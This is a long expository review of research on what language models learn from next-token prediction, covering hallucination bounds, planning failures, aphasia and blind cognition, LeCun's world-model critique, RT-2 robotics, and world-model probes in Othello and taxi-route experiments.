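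where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. If the last two terms are small and the model misjudges 10 per cent of the test items, it will generate errors at least about 20 per cent of the time.

The proof covers two kinds of mistake on the test. If the model classifies a tenth of all possible errors as valid, each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. If the model instead classifies valid texts as errors, it has given them too little probability, and other texts must have received the difference. Calibration keeps most of that difference on texts below the 1/|E| threshold. The valid texts among them can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

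The test is hardest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. They follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that isn't in its data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often a new mention will be of a missing fact, using the share of mentions in the data that are of facts appearing only once. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 mentions of birthdays are of people whose birthdays appear only once. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rest of the data doesn't contain that birthday. Similarly, the next new mention will be of a birthday missing from the data about 20 per cent of the time.

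Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already turned this into a lower bound on hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". With N training examples, of which a share s are facts that appear once, the following holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20 per cent, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent. With a million examples, the bound would be about 8 per cent because the correction for chance is larger. This lower bound doesn't mean that a model would make fewer errors.

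*Calibration* means that probabilities match frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on many days, it will rain on about 70 per cent of them. Kalai and colleagues require only a weak form of calibration, in which the model and the training distribution give about the same total probability to the texts the model rates above the threshold of 1/|E|. The difference between the two totals is δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling these probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A calibrated model must also answer about as often as the people in its data do, and people who write about a birthday usually know it.

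A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up this kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It predicts text very badly. Post-training can move a model in this direction, and reduces some errors, including common misconceptions. But it can also damage useful calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the two matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

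Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the remaining problem. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave credit only for correct answers, so guessing could never lower a model's score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

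In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on 4,326 factual questions, under ordinary grading and with stated penalties for wrong answers. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the score. Under the stated penalties, it raised every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such models for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

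The theorem is less worrying for pattern recognition, because it concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It allows for a model that invents birthdays but correctly infers the properties of a new material. Neither discoveries nor hallucinations appear in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory by assuming that some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If a share γ of the plausible statements a model generates are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of facts seen only once in training limits discoveries as well as forcing errors.

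One experiment trained models from two families on data about materials and gene regulation, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. The models then had to find answers that became known only after their original training data ended. Raising the share of facts that appeared once led to more discoveries. A model that produced nine falsehoods for every discovery would still be very useful where a quick test could tell them apart, but useless where nobody could check its answers.

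The objection is therefore serious for the strong version wherever a decision depends on obscure facts or the model has to be right the first time. The weak version can avoid the theorem because later training can teach a model to abstain, but only if developers reward abstaining.

### Knowing an answer without giving it

A model might infer something true and still not write it. Suppose a base model had inferred the correct explanation of Alzheimer's disease from the medical literature. After "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is", it should still continue with something like "not fully understood", because that is what people write. Predicting the correct explanation instead would increase its loss. Further pretraining on the same kind of text would only make the model better at predicting the usual answer.

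Prompting helps if some part of the training data makes the right answer likely. But no one has written a journal article that explains Alzheimer's disease. Asking a model to imitate a textbook from 2060 doesn't solve this, because today's data contains such text mostly as fiction, so the most likely continuation is an invented cure. Asking it to imitate Sutskever's imaginary wise person has the same problem.

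A more specific prompt could make the hidden answer more likely, but someone has to know what to put in it. If the answer has a probability of one in a million, making it nearly certain takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Those bits may amount to much of the answer. The alternative is to generate about a million continuations and check each one. Fine-tuning on questions and answers changes which writer the model imitates, but the new writer would also say the cause is unknown.

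*Inside-Out* (2025) reports evidence of such a gap for ordinary facts. In some cases, a model could rank the right answer to a question above every wrong candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. A model's output can therefore understate what it has learned, but this doesn't show that models contain undiscovered science, because people already knew these facts and recognising an answer that someone else supplies is much easier than finding it.

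Reinforcement learning favours answers that a grader scores highly, whether or not people usually write them. If a model produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts and a program can check proofs, training can make correct proofs more common. But if the right answer never appears, as in the cases from *Inside-Out*, training can't reinforce it directly, although practice on easier problems might eventually help the model find it. Training also depends on whether the grader can recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, but checking an explanation of Alzheimer's disease takes experiments, and a grader that only judges whether the explanation sounds convincing would reward convincing mistakes.

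This is a strong argument against the strong version, which allows prompts but no further changes to the weights. If anything, it supports the weak version, because it implies that a base model may contain useful knowledge that later training can bring out.

### Plans that next-token training can miss

A common complaint about language models is that their errors accumulate. This can happen when nothing catches or repairs a mistake, because each mistake becomes part of the text from which the model continues. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to output a special token after an invalid step, so that another program could restart the attempt. This made the models more reliable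 at finding paths through graphs and mazes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a deeper problem, in which the model never learns to plan in the first place. Their task uses a graph with several arms leading out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the starting point and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. Suppose the arms are 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 2 → 8, and the goal is 8. In training, the model sees the correct path up to each point and has to predict the next number:

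| Path so far | Next number | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 to 2 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 2 | Look up the connection that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 2 | 8 | Look up the connection that starts at 2 |

Only the choice of arm requires planning. After that, the model can look up each number from the one before, because training has revealed the correct arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it no longer learns from the later numbers how to trace paths back from the goal. It has to learn the whole procedure from the first choice alone, and learning only part of it doesn't help, because the choice would still be no better than a guess.

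In the experiments, models trained on 200,000 examples fitted them perfectly but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with d arms, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, or 50 per cent for two arms and 20 per cent for five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. A larger version of GPT-2 also failed, despite its pretraining.

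Reversing the answer solved the problem, because a model that has to write 8, 2, 5, 7 can look up every step. Another remedy is *teacherless training*, which hides the earlier part of the answer so that the model has to predict all of it from the graph. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. Later methods do better. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success on simple graphs of this kind when models learn to predict several tokens ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100 per cent accuracy on every graph shape tested for models that also learn to predict their own next internal state. It also reports that several methods of predicting more than one token at once made models worse at predicting the next token.

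Most of these remedies are still forms of prediction, so the failure comes from how training divides up the answer. A model could also write out the path backwards before it answers, which would turn the task into easy steps, but ordinary text often omits such working. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) nevertheless cites evidence that models trained to predict the next token represent information beyond that token and plan ahead internally. The graph task therefore shows only that next-token training can fail to teach planning.

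The problem is less drastic in open-ended tasks but may be more common. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." A writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last. In one of the paper's four artificial tasks, the model must name two children from a network and then their shared parent, in a combination that the training data didn't contain. The efficient method is to choose the parent first. A model trained to predict the next token instead learns to predict the parent from the two children, which is easy, and then has to learn pair by pair which children go together. The researchers estimate that this takes about n times as much data if each parent has n children.

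The researchers scored models by the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training raised a 2-billion-parameter model's share nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections. Diffusion models, which fill in all the tokens of an answer over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size. Next-token models most often failed by repeating their training data. Putting a random string before each training example, and a new one before each attempt, also made outputs more varied, even when the model always chose its most likely token. The researchers don't know why this works.

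These are small artificial tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. They didn't test reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning. In an early test on news summaries, training the larger models on several tokens at once made their summaries only slightly more varied. For now, the results count most against the strong version, since a base model may need impractical amounts of data to learn a plan that isn't stated in the text. They also count somewhat against the weak version, because fine-tuning a pretrained model on next tokens can leave the same gap.

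## Evidence from people and robots on what language carries

Most people learn about the world through language and their senses at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The most informative cases are those where one is missing, such as people who lost language after a stroke, people born blind, and models trained only on text.

### Thinking without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people use language mainly to share thoughts rather than to form them. If some kind of thinking required language, people who lost their language would lose that kind of thinking too. Brain damage, often from a stroke, can cause *aphasia*, a language impairment that in severe cases affects both vocabulary and grammar. Yet some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems,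 reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. In one test that Zimmer (2024) described in The New York Times, people with aphasia look at the numbers 123 and 321 and recognise that 456 should likewise be followed by 654.

Fedorenko and colleagues also cite brain scans of healthy people. Researchers locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads, for example, sentences and made-up words. They then check whether the same areas respond to other tasks. The language areas are largely inactive while people do mathematics, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs.

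In at least one exception, these areas do respond when people work out the meaning of events without using words, according to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. The researchers also tested two people whose strokes had badly damaged the language areas, neither of whom could name a single picture aloud, and concluded that the task didn't require those areas. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that people can do without it, which makes the evidence from aphasia stronger than the evidence from scans.

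All of this is compatible with the claim that text carries knowledge of the world, since that claim depends on people writing down what they know, whether or not they think in words. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that language is a powerful way of passing on knowledge. Some deaf children go for years with little or no language because they can't hear speech and nobody around them knows a sign language. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but many of their abilities suffer, which Fedorenko and colleagues say is to be expected when a child is cut off from such an important source of information.

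### What people lose without language

Lupyan and colleagues think language does more than pass on information. They cite experiments in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, and had more trouble learning rules when something interfered with their use of language. People without number words struggle with exact quantities even if they live among people who use numbers. Some people with aphasia find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires ignoring their other features.

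The brain scans don't rule this out, because language may help build an ability that later works without it. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with tasks about what other people believe, while adults with aphasia show no pronounced difficulty with them. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that children learn how other minds work largely by being told what people think. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain areas for language and reasoning are already separate in young children. This reply isn't decisive, because a child could learn something through language and store it elsewhere in the brain.

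Group studies of people with aphasia support Fedorenko and colleagues less than the individual cases do. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) compared 37 people with aphasia to 23 without it. All 60 had had a stroke in the left half of the brain.

| Task | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
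| Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 35% | 61% |
| Spotting what is missing from a drawing | 49% | 69% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |

Only the difference on the story task was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and injury size. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports reasoning, since the story task requires the most reasoning. But the gap on the missing-detail task was nearly as large, at 20 points compared with 26 on the story task. The people with aphasia also had injuries about four times as large on average, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. Strokes that damage language areas often damage nearby areas too.

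Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no exposure to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but badly on tasks that required reasoning. This is consistent with Lupyan's view, but she may also have done badly because someone who grows up without language misses most of what schools teach.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. A single person who reasons well after losing language is enough to show that adults can reason without it. Group averages can still show that language helps people reason, and both sides accept that people learn a great deal through it. Lupyan and colleagues also predict that AI systems trained only on nonlinguistic data would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. A direct test would need to compare such systems with ones trained on language.

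### Building a model of the world first

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions by their likely results. Babies have this ability before they can speak, and mice have it without language. Language then extends it enormously. Tenenbaum thinks AI companies have this order wrong, and he expects models that start from patterns in text to have uneven abilities. His example is GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders.

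Tenenbaum and his colleagues are developing an alternative in which a language model translates a description into a program that simulates the situation. For example, the situation might be a table with tall stacks of red blocks near the middle and short, mostly red stacks at the edge. The language model turns the description into code for a simulated table, and the simulation shows whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. The results, averaged over several translations and several runs of each, predicted people's answers almost as well as a similar method had for pictures of blocks.

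A later prototype also uses the language model to determine what the simulation should include. In one test, the prototype estimates the strength of players in a canoe race or a tug-of-war from the results of several matches. If the input also includes a player's illness, such as a stomach virus, the language model generates a description of how it might affect the result, and the program adds this to the simulation. The prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model alone.

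These early results measure agreement with people, not accuracy. They also don't show that text lacks the relevant knowledge. In the later prototype, the language model supplied the idea that illness weakens a player, and the simulation drew consistent inferences from it. This counts against the strong version of the claim for next-token prediction but supports the weak version.

### What blind people know about appearance

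People born blind can show how far language can replace a missing sense. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people on everything except colour.

The pattern of blind people's errors suggested that they had inferred much of what they knew about animals' appearance, apart from colour, from other facts, such as what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal, for instance, can work out that it has fur. If blind people had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words.

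In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about objects they had never come across. In these studies, language conveyed general principles about colour better than the colours of particular things. The theory of hallucination makes a similar distinction, predicting that models will make errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

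However, blind people learn from more than text. They can feel an animal's fur and the shape of a banana, and they learn language by talking with people who share their surroundings. A model trained only on text has none of this experience.

### Which parts of a concept text conveys

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models with people on about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been pretrained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. The models rated each word on 18 features, under almost the same instructions that more than 4,000 people had followed in two earlier surveys. Seven features had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people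 experience a flower by smelling it. The other five concerned movements of body parts, such as the legs or the torso.

People don't fully agree with one another on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Pretraining data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
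|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models' ratings still reflected some knowledge of the senses and movement, despite the zeros. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 means that both put the words in the same order. The correlation was above 0.90 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on how good or bad a word's meaning is. It was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 on how much a concept involves the feet and legs, and 0.27 and 0.76 on how much it involves sight.

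Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's advantage to its training on images. The more closely a feature was related to sight in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. The strength of a feature's relation to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between features, and about 26 per cent in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. But OpenAI has not published enough about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 for researchers to separate the effect of images from the effects of other changes.

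The results for taste suggest that other changes mattered too. GPT-4's ratings for taste matched people's ratings about as well as people's matched one another's, while GPT-3.5's were far worse. Neither model can taste, and pictures are unlikely to explain so large a gain, because in people's ratings, how much a concept involves taste is almost unrelated to how much it involves sight (a correlation of 0.01). A better explanation may be that text contains more information about taste than GPT-3.5 had learned from it.

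Most of the models do worst on movement, and Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People may rarely write about how they move, in which case more text on the subject would help. Or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body in a way that knowledge of colour doesn't depend on having eyes. Fine-tuning seems to help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance.

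The models in the study are several generations old, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The tests also measure whether a model can reproduce what people associate with a word such as "kick", not whether it can use that information to act, for example by controlling a leg.

### LeCun's case against relying on text

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found the company AMI Labs, argues that text contains too little information for human-level intelligence. He supports this with a rough calculation, which Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) gives in an edited Chinese transcript of a talk at a computer vision conference. The public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, at two or three bytes each. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, gives the figures for a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours.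 Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second:

text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

sight: 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from their training text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

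The calculation shows that sight provides a lot of data, but not that this data is more useful than text. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next, while text is rarely so repetitive. An hour of kitchen video takes up more bytes than a chemistry textbook but contains much less information about chemistry. Finzi and colleagues' estimates of learnable structure also suggest that most of the information in raw images is effectively noise.

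Blind children also pose a difficulty for the argument, because they receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that comparisons between people and models should include blind and deafblind people, and should count the images that leading models train on. LeCun could reply that touch and hearing provide enough experience of the physical world without sight. That may be true, but it would mean that the quantity of visual data isn't what matters.

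LeCun's example of learning to drive is more persuasive. A 17-year-old can learn in about 20 hours of practice, whereas companies with billions of hours of driving data still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager learns easily because of knowledge gained from 17 years of earlier experience, so the example fits the general idea of pretraining, in which broad learning makes a later task quick to learn. But LeCun disputes that text can provide this broad learning.

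### Predicting the physical world

LeCun's other objection is that a model can't predict video the way it predicts text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited. A video has far too many possible next frames for this, and much of what they contain is impossible to predict. If a camera is filming the corner of a room, someone may walk in from outside the picture, and nothing in the current frame shows what that person will be wearing. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun says that video generators deal with this by inventing plausible details.

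His alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns video into a more abstract representation, which can leave out details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Another part of the system predicts the representation of what comes next, and training reduces the difference between this prediction and the representation of what actually came next. Training must also prevent the encoder from giving every video the same representation, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. LeCun says that AMI Labs' models of this kind can already recognise physically impossible events in videos.

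LeCun also wants the system to predict the results of actions so that it can make decisions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. The system could then try several actions in its model and choose the one with the best predicted result. LeCun told his audience that almost none of today's *agentic* systems, which take actions themselves, can predict the results of their actions.

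JEPA still learns by prediction, so LeCun objects to predicting text or raw pixels, not to prediction in general. Text also avoids some of the problem he describes, because the writer has already decided which details matter. "The cup fell off the table and broke" leaves out the position of every fragment, as a good abstract representation should. This is very useful if the task depends on the details the writer kept, but a robot trying to catch the cup needs others that hardly anyone writes down.

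Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, he could be wrong about tasks on a computer. A model that can't load a dishwasher might still find errors in software or choose good chess moves, because it can receive everything relevant to those tasks as tokens. LeCun accepts that language models can write code, do mathematics and pass the bar exam, but he says they are "completely useless" with real signals from video and industrial sensors. This objection also applies to tasks on a computer, because a model can receive sensor readings as tokens without a robot.

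### A robot with and without pretraining

Robots allow a more direct test, because researchers can train them on the same movements with and without earlier training on text and images. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) did this at Google DeepMind in *RT-2*. They started with vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and fine-tuned them on recordings of robot arms doing simple tasks in an office kitchen, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. They wrote each movement as a short string of numbers giving the change in the arm's position and rotation and how far the gripper should close. The models could then learn to control the robot as they had learned to write, by predicting the next token.

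The researchers compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier, much smaller model trained on the same robot data without this broad pretraining. On familiar tasks, both succeeded a little over 90 per cent of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-1 succeeded about 32 per cent of the time and RT-2 about 62 per cent. Pretraining therefore nearly doubled the robot's success rate in new situations but made little difference to tasks it had practised.

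RT-1 and RT-2 differ in size and design, so the researchers also trained one 5-billion-parameter model in several ways. It succeeded in about 9 per cent of unfamiliar situations when trained on the robot data alone, and in about 42 per cent when pretrained first. RT-1 did much better with the same robot data, so the 9 per cent figure probably understates what a model can learn from it. A 5-billion-parameter model needs far more data than the robots had collected.

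The pretraining included very many images, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from text. It supports the weak version of the claim for broad pretraining on text and images. RT-2 could move a can to a photograph of a named celebrity because pretraining had taught it to recognise the celebrity, even though the robot data contained no such task. But it learned no new movements from the web, and could only combine and redirect those already in the robot data.

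## Controlled experiments where the right answer is known

RT-2's success rates show that pretraining helped the robot, but not what the model had learned about its surroundings. It is easier to test what a model has learned in small artificial worlds, where researchers know the rules that generated the data and can check whether the model has learned them.

### A board inside the model

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Working out what the board looks like from a list of moves therefore requires replaying the game.

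Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Each square was a token, and the model was not given the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares are next to each other. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed all games beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02 per cent.

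To find out how the model did it, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small separate program trained to extract information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Their probe classified each square as empty, black or white. At best, it misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when applied to a model with random weights, so the probe alone couldn't account for the low error rate.

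A probe can also detect information that a model never uses. The researchers therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, and then let the model continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board. They differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which is good evidence that the model was using an internal board to choose its moves.

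At first, simple linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of the board's squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, not as black or white. Linear probes worked with these categories, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to edit the model's representation of the board. Researchers can therefore miss a world model if they probe for the wrong categories. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

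Othello-GPT did less well when trained on championship games, predicting illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time, and the best probe misclassified about 9 per cent of squares. The smaller dataset, about 140,000 games, may explain this. But experts also play a narrow range of moves, and a model can learn their habits without learning everything the rules allow.

### The taxi map

A model can make legal moves with very little understanding of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

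The main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as north, north-west, east. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. The models did very well by the usual standards. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of unfamiliar trips.

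The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The first, *compression*, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second, *distinction*, uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible in one but not the other. A perfect map would score 1 on both.

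| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional random errors don't seem to explain this, because adding them to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

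These faults mattered when a ride departed from the model's chosen route. With no turns changed, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the turns with other legal ones at random, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of the turns were replaced.

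Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later looked inside this last model and reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that it did contain an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They also edited the taxi's position in the activations. The model's next turn was then right for the new position in 93 per cent of test cases, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection.

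The failures came from how the model kept track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. Long rides that were still far from their destination were rare in training, and on these the pattern for the current intersection weakened and another could replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. An incoherent map drawn from a model's mistakes therefore doesn't prove that its internal map is incoherent, though a model that often loses track of its position is of little use for navigation even if its internal map is perfect.

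This more favourable finding doesn't extend to the other models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in the one trained with varying traffic. The random routes were also the largest dataset, but the difference in results seems too large for quantity alone to explain. The type of route probably matters too, because the best routes give little information about where most of the other streets go.

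### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides, comets and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity that explains them.

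Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions as tokens. The horizontal and vertical coordinates each had 7,000 possible values. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

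To test what the model had learned, the researchers developed an *inductive bias probe*. The probes used on Othello-GPT look at activations, while this one fine-tunes the model on a small new task and examines how it fills in the cases it wasn't shown. If the model has learned to treat its data as a series of boards, for instance, it should apply what it learns about one board to the same board reached by other moves.

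For a world with a limited number of states, such as Othello boards, the researchers give every state a random label of 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat the process with 100 sets of labels. Two measures summarise the results:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

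Suppose that move lists A and B lead to the same board, while C leads to a different one. A model that has learned to represent move lists by their boards should always give A and B the same label, but should give A and C the same label only about half the time, since their labels are independent. Both measures are necessary because a model that labels everything 0 would score perfectly on the first without distinguishing any boards. The researchers rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

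After pretraining on 20 million Othello games, a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. An identical network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the model no better at respecting boards and worse at distinguishing them. This seems to be mainly because it grouped together boards with the same legal next moves. Grouping them makes sense for a model trained to predict the next move, because the differences between such boards can only matter later in the game.

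Other results in the same study are more favourable to pretraining. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one without pretraining. The pretrained model must have learned a good deal about the board that carried over to this new task. But it did not rely on the board when given only 100 arbitrary labels.

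For orbits, the relevant state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on simple functions of this state and found that it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also gave it a more direct test of Newton's law, which says that the force between a planet and its sun is

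F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance should reduce the force to a quarter.

The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the direction and strength of the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true value at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method that received the true state and copied the forces from the two most similar known points did well, so the examples contained enough information to make good predictions.

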